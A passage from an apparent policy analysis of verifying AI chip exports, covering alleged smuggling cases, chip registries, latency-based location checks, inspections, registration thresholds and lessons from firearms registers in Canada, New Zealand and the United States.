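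Bloomberg Government's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) describes Company-1 as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort. It names Alibaba as one of several suspected final customers, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. This is weaker evidence than a criminal charge, which is itself only an allegation that prosecutors intend to prove. In November 2026, the Department of Justice counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations. Its statement does not give the number of convictions.

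According to the indictment, Company-1 could neither store nor use the quantities of servers it was buying. If so, somebody could have noticed without visiting a site. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. Even if they had all been H100s, they would have needed about 80 megawatts, and half of them were probably B200s, which draw more. A seller or licensing official could ask a buyer of that size to name the data centre and show its electricity contract. This check needs no serial numbers, and a company with only a rented office would find it hard to pass, though one with a real, half-empty data centre might succeed.

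The case also shows a weakness in relying on sellers. A manufacturer has good records, but the employees who decide what to ship may profit from the sale. If prosecutors are right, some of the people who should have been screening customers were arranging the diversion. A registry that took its first entries from these employees would have the same problem, unless chipmakers, server makers and buyers each reported separately.

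### What inspectors see

Inspectors in the Supermicro case allegedly saw stand-in equipment in place of the real servers. If they did, more visits of the same kind would not have helped.

An inspector has to confirm that working chips are present and that they are the chips on the list. Counting servers confirms neither, and labels can be false. The inspector can instead read an identifier electronically from a running chip and have the chip do a short calculation. The speed of the calculation shows whether the chip is the model that the buyer declared. The inspector then needs to look up the identifier in the registry to tell whether the chip belongs at this address or came from another company.

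Even a perfect match shows only what was there on the day of the visit. Tom's Hardware mentions cases in which smugglers removed chips from servers after an inspection, and an accusation that a company set up "ghost" data centres to pass audits and then shipped the chips onwards. A single audit at installation cannot catch this. Later random visits could, but by then the chips will probably be in China, so the visits would mainly help punish the seller and stop the next shipment.

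### Whether a registry would have helped

The record supports a fairly narrow criticism of visits. Officials and Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites several times in 2024 and 2025 without establishing where its chips were. Either the 50,000 chips went to China and the visits missed a very large diversion, or the chips were in warehouses all along and the visits failed to clear an honest company. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, visits missed an even larger diversion there.

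With a registry, inspectors could have tested Megaspeed's holdings quickly. Suppose that it had listed all 136,000 chips with their serial numbers and addresses, and that 50,000 were not where the list put them. The chance that at least one of five randomly chosen chips would have been missing is

$$1 - \left(\frac{86{,}000}{136{,}000}\right)^5 \approx 90\%$$

Megaspeed could also have given the innocent explanation in advance by registering the warehouses as the chips' location. Inspectors could then have gone there and read the numbers.

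The test would still have worked despite a few clerical errors. If an honest company had the wrong address for 1 per cent of its chips, five checks would turn up an error only about 5 per cent of the time, and a second sample would show whether the problem was widespread.

A registry without visits would have achieved much less, because Company-1 could have kept declaring servers that the brokers had taken away. An official might have asked where the company was keeping about 80,000 chips, but only if officials were checking whether companies' declared holdings could fit in their buildings.

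Better detection also helps little if officials are slow to act. People familiar with the Megaspeed case told Bloomberg that the Bureau of Industry and Security had enough evidence to move forward, but that the Justice Department asked it to pause its work in late 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The government put the company on the Entity List 17 months after the end-use check. During that time, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of the most advanced chips on the market, about a third as many as had gone missing from Nvidia's count.

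The case for a chip registry therefore rests on calculations and on the failures of a system without one. The United States has not yet run a general registry alongside its end-use checks, so nobody knows how many holders would register, how accurate their entries would be, or how quickly smugglers would learn to produce entries that pass inspection.

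## Checking chip locations remotely

Between inspections, a chip's recorded location in a registry is only as reliable as the holder's last report. Location verification uses technical means to confirm roughly where a chip is without a visit. A holder could still make false entries, but the regulator would also expect a timely signal from each chip.

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to data centres. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that GPS is usually accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, but warns that anyone can fake a position for as little as 200 dollars. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the signals also often fail to get through a data centre's walls. IAPS prefers timing messages between the chip and servers at known places. This is accurate only to within 10 to 1,000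 km, but it is harder to fake because no message travels faster than light.

### From delay to distance

A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. The owner can't prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time, and the signature ties the reply to one entry in the registry.

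An unsigned proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds practical details. Most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor has to pass the messages on, and designers must make sure the processor can't sign them in the chip's place. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, since congestion can only add delay.

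Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the round trip takes $t$ seconds, the distance $d$ between landmark and chip can't exceed

$$d \leq \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}\ \text{km}$$

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within $200{,}000 \times 0.01 / 2 = 1{,}000$ km. It is probably much closer, because signing takes time and cables rarely run straight.

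Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on the border. If the landmark is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip isn't in mainland China or on Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur that got a reply within one millisecond would place the chip within 100 km of that city, ruling out Singapore. Taiwan is harder, because the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A landmark on Taiwan's west coast would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to exclude the Chinese mainland.

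Slow replies prove very little. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km of the landmark, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai. An owner can always add delay, so a regulator who acted only on proof that a chip was in China would rarely act. The rule has to require a fast reply to a landmark near the registered address and treat anything else as a failed check.

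The regulator could also assume a lower speed. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which all but 0.04 per cent of internet paths were slower than four ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum. At that speed, the 10-millisecond bound shrinks to about 670 km. But this bound depends on the speed of ordinary internet traffic rather than a physical limit, so a well-funded cheat with an unusually direct private line might keep a chip farther away and still reply in time.

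### Tests on real hardware

The most detailed location measurements come from a preprint, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026). Alpay and Alpay rented machines containing Nvidia chips and timed connections to them from internet probes whose positions are published. For a machine with a B200, 169 probes around the world responded. One reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, so they discarded its result. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its declared data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

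The same method placed a machine with an older V100 only within 270 km of its declared site, because the nearest reliable probe was farther away. In a weaker run with 30 landmarks, the tightest bound was 3,168 km. The timing ruled out nine of 11 decoys but did not distinguish the declared site in Sofia from Reykjavik. Accuracy evidently depends more on how close the landmarks are to the chip than on the model of chip.

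For the B200, the probes timed responses from the machine's open network port, not a signed reply from the chip. This located the server, and Alpay and Alpay relied on separate measurements of memory timing to identify the chip inside it. The machines were ordinary rentals whose owners presumably weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the results show what accuracy is possible with a cooperative host, but not how often the method would detect cheating.

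Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical possession of a chip and specialist laboratory equipment could potentially extract its secret key. A decoy at the approved address could then use the key to answer the landmarks while the real chip ran elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record how it responds to a set of test programs, and landmarks would later have it run one of them again.

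Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200s, with two versions of the test and ten runs of each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. With so few chips, the 95 per cent confidence interval for paired runs still extends down to 98.5 per cent. If 1.5 per cent of checks went wrong in a registry of a million chips, the regulator would have 15,000 errors to sort out in each round. They also say that someone has to test whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

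Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a cheat who finished it 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance. The experiment tested whether a fingerprint can identify a chip. A usable location check would also need a much shorter test, or one whose running time nobody could reduce.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is switched on and connected. One that does not respond may be in a warehouse, on a ship, waiting for repair, switched off because its owner has no work for it, or in a data centre that the owner keeps off the internet for security. It may also be in China with its connection to the landmarks blocked. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

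The boxed equipment at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre could not have responded to a location check from a landmark server. The chips that Nvidia later said were in warehouses could not have responded either, unless somebody had plugged them in.

Silence is still useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose that 1 per cent of registered chips have been diverted and never answer, and that 3 per cent of the honest ones are silent in a given week. The chance that a silent chip has been diverted is

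$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.03} \approx 25\%$$

Inspectors would need to check eight randomly chosen silent chips, meaning chips that don't respond to location checks, for a 90 per cent chance of finding a diverted one. They would need to check 229 if they chose from the whole registry. If 30 per cent of the chips that hadn't been diverted were silent, they would need to check about 70 silent chips. The regulator can shorten the list of silent chips to inspect by having owners report chips that they store, sell or scrap, and by waiting to see which ones respond again. The unsigned proposal recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip.

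These savings disappear if the smuggler can fake replies, because the diverted chips will then be among those that answer. Inspectors should therefore also visit some chips that have passed every location check.

Older chips may lack the necessary functions. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia planned to offer its location software first on its Blackwell chips and was still exploring how to support the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the Ampere generation. If a chip model can't report its location, the regulator will have to check it some other way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several unanswered questions about the method, including how accurate it is around countries subject to export controls and whether it would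 work for millions of chips.

A chip that passes every location check may still be doing forbidden work. The chips in Southeast Asia that Megaspeed rented to Chinese customers could all have passed a check while those customers were using them. A firm could also lend chips to a secret project across town without failing the check, since a bound of 100 km covers a whole city.

### Visits and video

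*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), another IAPS report, compares these measurements with other ways of checking where chips are. It considers methods that could be in use within about a year. The table gives the report's ratings and the main difficulty with each method.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
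| On-site inspection | High | High | Expensive, and the holder can stage equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, during installation | False video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate | False video |
| Sending in randomly chosen chips | High | Moderate | Needs a registry and trained staff |
| Timing replies from the chip | High | Low | Works only once chips are installed and connected |

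The "high" rating for timing replies is a forecast, since officials don't yet use the method to enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype on H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates the method's feasibility as high, but describes it as relatively imprecise and gives a timeline of two to four years.

On-site inspection gets the same rating despite the Supermicro case. According to the indictment, the defendants put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas, and one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them against a list submitted beforehand and test that the equipment runs. Inspections and remote location checks are harder to beat together than either is alone.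 A replica can fool an inspector who only reads labels, but it can't sign a landmark's challenge. If a decoy were answering with a stolen key, an inspector could discover that the real chip was gone.

Arms inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The IAEA watches nuclear material with cameras housed in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq had remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, which would film anyone who tampers with it. Each camera would also hold a cryptographic certificate that lets the auditor confirm which device sent the pictures.

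In a guided video tour, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, then ten serial numbers chosen on the spot. Since software can now generate convincing false video in real time, the auditor should make requests that nobody could have prepared for, such as asking the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just sent. Unlike timing, a tour can include boxed or unplugged chips. However, it can't easily show that a chip with the right label is genuine, and the employee still controls where the camera goes.

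Avellar and Grunewald also update the case for having owners send in randomly chosen chips. Fist and Grunewald had assumed that about 5 per cent of chips fail each year, but a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that operators physically replaced only about 0.45 per cent a year, or nine in 2,000. Calling in one chip in 2,000 each year would therefore add about a ninth to normal removals, instead of a hundredth, though the burden would still be small.

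The proposal would combine the methods, using timing for routine checks, video for periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports and unexplained results. This makes sense if landmarks can confirm the locations of most chips cheaply. If a large share of chips are idle, offline or too old for timing checks, following up on them will take more inspectors than the Bureau of Industry and Security is likely to have.

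### Security, cost and trust

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that any feature that makes chips "call home" gives attackers a new way in, and that proxy networks can reroute the signals. CSIS reports similar objections, including that artificial delays can be used to fake a location.

Supporters respond convincingly to concerns about proxies and delays, since both lengthen the round trip and the regulator can count a slow reply as a failure. A hacked landmark or a decoy with a stolen key is more dangerous.

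On the danger to customers, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location verification, replies that a software update can use identity functions already built into the chips, with no new hardware vulnerabilities. That deals with only part of Hoefer's objection, because software can have vulnerabilities too. Someone would have to examine the actual program to settle the matter. (Who may see the location data is a separate problem.)

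The direct costs look modest. CSIS and IAPS estimate that the firmware would cost under 1 million dollars, and a network of landmarks 2.5 to 12.5 million dollars a year. Spread over a million chips that cost about 31,000 dollars each, the higher figure is 12.50 dollars per chip a year. CSIS adds that companies would have to pay for audits, staff and responses to false alarms, and Hoefer expects most of this burden to fall on firms that already obey the rules. Critics also point out that major changes to a chip take two to three years, which is a strong objection to a short deadline for new hardware but a weaker one to a software update.

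Trust is the hardest of the three to judge. CSIS compares location checks to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan that would have given the government access to encrypted communications and that led foreign firms to advertise alternatives. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could track users or be switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips contained any backdoor. The episode supports the critics' fear that buyers will be suspicious, but the suspicion arose without any legal requirement to track chips.

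IAPS replies that verification could help trade, because a government that can check individual chips has less need to restrict exports to whole countries. In its design, the owner uses the system to prove a claim about the chip's location, and the regulator can't monitor the chip without the owner's cooperation. Whether foreign buyers would accept this depends on how much the licensing rules are relaxed in return, and nobody has made them a firm offer.

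Both camps still want some in-person checks. CSIS calls for more rigorous end-use checks overseas, and Hoefer wants better verification of how buyers use chips. Supporters need visits because a failed remote check doesn't show whether a chip that didn't respond is in storage or in another country, and because landmarks can't detect unregistered chips.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

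Nvidia now requires some customers to use tracking software, although its 2025 blog post, quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, had "No Backdoors" in its title. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since the post attacked secret backdoors and customers install the tracking software themselves. The program, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional tool for managing data centres. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings better access to chips.

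On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that a small program on the customer's servers collects information about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Operators can then verify the chips' identities and locations for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The program is not a GPS device and cannot switch the chips off remotely.

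Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is probably about 1 per cent or less of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to customers who don't comply. The announcement covers neoclouds, so a smuggler could pose as another kind of buyer.

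The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location checking. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the industry 180 days to add location verification to exported AI chips, followed by a study of stronger measures. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved in March 2026 calls for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate", so timing a chip's replies is one option among several. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

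By November 2026, the Senate had put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his was the last approval needed from congressional leaders. As of early December, Congress had not yet published or passed the final text, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

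Eastland describes the current requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Inventory monitoring could be much weaker than location tracking, especially if the Commerce Department accepted an inventory that holders updated themselves.

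## Hardware spread over many small holders

Inspectors could visit the data centres of the five companies that hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, but the rest has many more owners. One argument is that registries suit these smaller owners better than inspections do. Inspectors have to travel to each site, so their work grows as the hardware spreads, whereas registration can begin at a few producers, however many people later buy the chips.

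### Whether registration scales better

The number of visits inspectors need depends on what the visits are for. If a regulator wants every holder to face the same chance of a visit, the number of visits grows with the number of sites. A one in ten chance each year takes 200 visits for 2,000 sites and 10,000 for 100,000. If the regulator only wants to know whether anyone is cheating, the number depends on the share of sites that break the rules, so a longer list needn't mean more visits.

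American gun regulation gives an idea of the work involved in inspections and registrations. According to its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) made 8,472 inspections that year to check whether licensed gun businesses and collectors were following the rules. It also processed registrations for 5.8 million weapons of the few types that owners must register federally, such as machine guns and silencers. These figures don't measure equal amounts of verification, because processing a form is not the same as checking that it is true. Counting inspections of every kind, ATF's 722 investigators made about 33 each. At that rate, 10,000 visits a year to small chip holders would take about 300 inspectors.

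The claim that there are few producers is right for new chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and think only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. China is building its own supply chain, so the number of producers may grow, but it will still be small.

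A factory can supply only a chip's first entry, however, so the holder has to report every later sale, move or breakdown. If 100,000 holders update their entries every 90 days, the registry will receive about 400,000 updates a year. If 1 per cent are late or wrong, officials will have to follow up about 4,000 a year. They can do much of that by email, so each additional holder adds work but costs less than under a programme of visits.

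The argument is therefore right about cost, but it doesn't follow that a registry can replace visits, because a small holder can file a false entry as easily as a large one can.

### Ten thousand forbidden chips

A hypothetical violator has 10,000 forbidden chips and can keep them in one building or split them into 625 groups of 16. We assume for now that every site is on the regulator's list and that inspectors always recognise the violation when they arrive.

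If the building is one of 2,000 listed sites, the chance that inspectors reach it is simply the share of sites they visit, so they need 1,800 visits for a 90 per cent chance. If the 625 groups are among 100,000 listed sites, the number of visits that gives a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one is

$$\frac{\ln(0.1)}{\ln(1 - 625/100{,}000)} \approx 370$$

Splitting the chips has made the violator about five times easier to catch, although the list is 50 times as long. One site in 160 now breaks the rules, instead of one in 2,000.

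| | One site with 10,000 chips | 625 sites with 16 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sites | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Visits for a 90% chance of reaching at least one | 1,800 | about 370 |
| Forbidden chips those visits find on average | 9,000 | 37 |
| Forbidden chips found if the sites are not on the list | 0 | 0 |

The violator still gains from spreading out his chips, because he loses few of them each time inspectors find a group. In the 370 visits, inspectors would find two or three of his groups on average, leaving more than 99 per cent of his chips running. They would have to visit about 50,000 sites at random to find half of the groups, but far fewer if papers or staff at one site led them to the others.

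Inspectors also learn less from a small site. A building with 10,000 chips working on one unapproved job is hard to explain innocently, but 16 chips in a back room could belong to a careless start-up. If 1 per cent of honest small holders have some irregularity, inspectors will find about four of them in the 370 visits, along with the two or three real violators.

This assumes that the 625 groups are listed. If only a tenth of them are, inspectors need about 3,700 visits, and if none are, visits to listed sites will never find one. Those visits would also miss a single unlisted site with 10,000 chips, but that site would draw about ten megawatts, so officials would have other ways to look for it. A group of 16 chips draws only about as much power as a dozen American homes. Dispersal therefore helps a violator mainly by making the hardware easier to keep off the list.

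### Where to set the registration threshold

A rule can also deliberately exempt small holders by requiring registration only for holdings above a certain size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets this registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, so a group of exactly 16 H100 chips would not have to register.

An American executive order set a far higher level. From October 2023 to January 2025, it required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, as Rahman notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). An H100 performs $989 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the order's level was equal to

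$$\frac{10^{20}}{989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 101{,}000\ \text{H100s}$$

That is about 6,300 times the treaty's threshold. The two rules had different aims. The order asked developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP. A cluster of that size would take about a month to do that much computation at 40 per cent of peak speed. The draft treaty would ban runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which the same cluster could reach in seven hours.

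Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because a single group of that size is too slow to be useful to a violator. Even using faster 8-bit arithmetic and running at 50 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. The threshold would also spare hobbyists, because very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of chips.

A lower threshold adds entries to the list, most of them belonging to honest people, and forces a violator who wants to stay off the list to use more sites. The table shows how many groups are needed to keep 10,000 H100s at or below each threshold, and what Scher and colleagues think about finding groups of that size.

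| Registration threshold (H100-equivalents) | Groups needed for 10,000 chips | How hard a group of that size is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 625 | Likely to be challenging |

Using more sites involves more landlords, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. If one person at each of 625 sites knew the secret, and each had the 1 per cent yearly chance of reporting it assumed earlier, a report within a year would be almost certain. It would be much less likely if most of them thought they were looking after an ordinary server.

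Scher and colleagues' treaty considers connections between chips as well as size. It treats chips in different places as one cluster if they are networked for a shared job, so the 625 groups would have to register once they began working together. The violator wouldn't comply, but inspectors who found two connected groups could prove a violation without knowing what the chips were computing.

Rahman proposes adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, to the threshold's limit on speed, because chip memory restricts how large a model a group can hold. He expects this to make evasion more expensive but not impossible. The draft treaty has the same memory limit and requires a group that exceeds either limit to register.

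Another option is to reduce the number of sites. Under the draft treaty, governments could not let chips be spread over so many places that monitoring became infeasible, and the treaty's technical body could ask them to consolidate further. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is especially onerous, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. But a university that bought its own machines to keep sensitive data on the premises would probably find it onerous.

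For chips below the threshold, the treaty requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and spot new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered requiring a formal record of every such sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few chips to remain outside the listed clusters once governments finish listing them. That expectation is untested, and if it is wrong, 10,000 chips in small groups could go unnoticed.

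They also discuss lowering the threshold in stages. Governments might declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those above 10,000 in the next 30, and so on. This would give inspectors time to build up capacity, but it would also give owners of small clusters time to hide them.

### Training across many sites

A threshold works best if small groups of chips can't easily combine their work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how new training methods have made combining work easier by reducing the data that chips have to exchange.

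Kryś and colleagues distinguish two practices that people often confuse in policy discussions. In distributed training, one organisation runs a single training job at several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community of contributors lends the computers and no central body coordinates the work. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres each, and Kryś and colleagues expect power shortages at single sites to make this more common. Decentralised training was less advanced in mid-2025. Start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on chips on different continents, but those models did worse on tests than conventionally trained ones of similar size.

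If a company trains a model across five large data centres, officials can still list and visit each one. A fully decentralised project would be much harder to regulate, because nobody could declare the whole run or stop it. No project was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote.

They also warn that someone could split a run across several cloud providers to stay below a reporting limit. The providers would probably have to share information to notice this. Kryś and colleagues find that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

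Rahman models large training runs on clusters below the proposed registration thresholds and finds that such runs could exceed the training limits in existing and proposed rules.

Rahman's exact figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest published run of the kind he studies used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a hundredth of what he expects to be feasible. He took his main efficiency estimates from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters and applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large. He considers the general finding robust but says the precise values are very uncertain above $10^{26}$ FLOP. The extrapolation is much shorter for the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, because the largest published run reached about half of that. The threat from small sites is therefore more credible for a low limit than for a high one.

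Rahman also rates several countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, if governments put them in place.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
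| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not results from a trial. They fit the sampling example fairly well. A registry that covers nearly all chips makes it hard for a private group to collect thousands of them unnoticed, while a challenge inspection requires a suspected address, and small sites rarely draw suspicion. A state, however, could keep some chips off the registry, for instance by making its own chips, and pressure anyone who might report them. Rahman rates the monitoring of internet traffic "very low" against both kinds of violator.

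Distributed training weakens a registry of data centres more than a registry of chips. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change how developers can use computing power but don't reduce how much they need, so export controls remain relevant. A violator who spreads 10,000 chips over 625 sites still has to get all 10,000. A regulator that recorded every sale from the factory onwards could notice that related buyers had bought many small lots, even if each lot was too small to require inspection. A government could therefore set a low threshold for recording sales and a higher one for inspections.

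*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more fundamental objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. The paper also warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

Mueller's objection is persuasive for ordinary computers but less so for specialised chips that come from a few factories. How much the objection matters depends on whether home computers could do the same work as those chips. Folding@Home, a volunteer project, used about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues, though its calculations were very different from AI training. They would like a precise estimate of how much computing power consumer chips could supply. If gaming computers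 were enough to train a leading model, a complete registry would have to extend to private homes, as firearms registers do.

### Firearms registers in Canada and New Zealand

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 led to the registration of all legally owned guns, including ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. The programme had a net cost of 946 million Canadian dollars by March 2005, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006). That total covers licensing, which screens people, as well as registration, which lists guns, so the figure near a billion dollars that critics of registration often cite is not the cost of registration alone. The government later capped spending on registration at 25 million dollars a year, about 30 per cent of the programme's annual funding. At a committee hearing in 2006, an MP put the long-gun registry's cost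 at roughly 15 million dollars, according to openparliament.ca.

Much of the total was spent on computers and start-up problems. The first information system cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because developers began work before the legislation and regulations were final. Developers of a chip registry could make the same mistake if they started while governments were still arguing about which chips it covered.

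The Canada Firearms Centre, which ran the programme, estimated in 2004 that almost 90 per cent of gun owners had complied with the licensing rules. It dropped the estimate the following year because the underlying data were becoming outdated. Compliance with registration is less certain. An older register had listed about 1.2 million restricted and prohibited guns, which owners had to register again by January 2003. About half were still missing from the new system when the auditors reported. Some of those guns may no longer have existed, since a 1994 study had found many of the old entries outdated or wrong.

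To get more people to register, the government accepted incomplete descriptions and planned to correct them when a gun was transferred. By October 2004, only 27 per cent of registered guns had been verified. The centre then verified almost 142,000 more as they were transferred. In that group, 12 per cent of certificates had the wrong make and 3 per cent had the wrong serial number. Only 0.1 per cent had the wrong legal class, so the register was much more reliable for determining what kind of licence an owner needed than for identifying a particular gun.

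An error rate of 3 per cent in serial numbers would be a serious problem for a chip registry that relied on sampling. If inspectors checked 229 chips in a stock with 1 per cent missing, they would expect to find about two missing chips and seven wrong numbers, each of which would look like a missing chip until somebody investigated it.

The checking was weak. It relied on about 3,000 volunteers, who had three hours of training and could verify their own guns, and nobody reviewed their work. The centre offered telephone checks to owners who had trouble getting to a volunteer. These made up about a fifth of all checks from October 2004, and the centre had not studied whether they made the records less accurate.

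The centre also had trouble acting on what the register contained. Between July and October 2005, it revoked the certificates for 2,653 guns because their owners' licences had expired, but it didn't know what had happened to 62 per cent of them. Officials knew from the register which guns to look for, but they had no inspectors to send. They could ask the local police, but the police had no duty to tell the centre if they had seized or destroyed a gun, and 23 per cent of revocation notices were undeliverable.

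By 2006, the Canadian government had announced legislation to abolish the long-gun registry, according to a Canadian House of Commons transcript. Registration of long guns ended in 2012. The auditors' findings concern the quality of the records, as they did not examine whether the programme had made the public safer.

New Zealand has taken a slower approach. It opened a register in June 2023, as part of the reforms after the 2019 Christchurch terrorist attack, and gave licence holders until mid-2028 to enter their guns. In May 2025, 36 per cent of licence holders were in the register (Scoop, *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm*). By 22 June 2026, 63 per cent were, or 138,115 of 219,955 (New Zealand Police, *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms*, 2026). They had registered 683,435 guns, about five each. The number of registered guns rose to 703,894 by the end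 of July (Firearms Safety Authority, *Licensing and Registry Snapshot*, 2026).

At the pace since May 2025, the remaining licence holders would all be registered by early 2028, though the last to come forward may be the most reluctant. The 37 per cent who have not registered are not necessarily breaking the law, because the deadline hasn't passed. The figure of 219,955 includes only licence holders, so the published rate could reach 100 per cent even if no illegally owned guns were registered.

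Police mostly use the register when they find a gun in the course of other work. RNZ (2026) reports that officers investigating illegal hunting in one district seized 31 guns, and the authorities suspended six people's licences. The register lets police look up who is supposed to have each gun and also bring charges for breaking the registration rules.

### Inspecting American gun dealers

The United States has no general federal register of ordinary guns. Businesses that make or sell them need a licence and must record each gun they acquire and pass on. ATF investigators inspect these businesses, so the government checks thousands of businesses instead of millions of owners.

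In fiscal 2025 there were 127,739 firearms licensees, of whom 49,984 were collectors. If none of the 8,472 compliance inspections went to collectors, the other licensees would be inspected about once every nine years on average. Investigators found no violations in 54 per cent of inspections. Most violations concerned paperwork. The most common, cited 40,763 times, was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns coming in and going out. ATF's inspections led to 83 licence revocations, and in 881 other cases the business closed or gave up its licence.

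ATF reported higher figures for the previous year, with 9,696 inspections and 195 revocations. *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities*, from the advocacy site Smoking Gun, attributes the fall in inspections partly to the loss of 135 investigators. Having fewer investigators can't explain why revocations fell from 2 per cent of inspections to 1 per cent. A new penalty policy, which ATF announced in May 2025 (ATF 2025), may be part of the reason.

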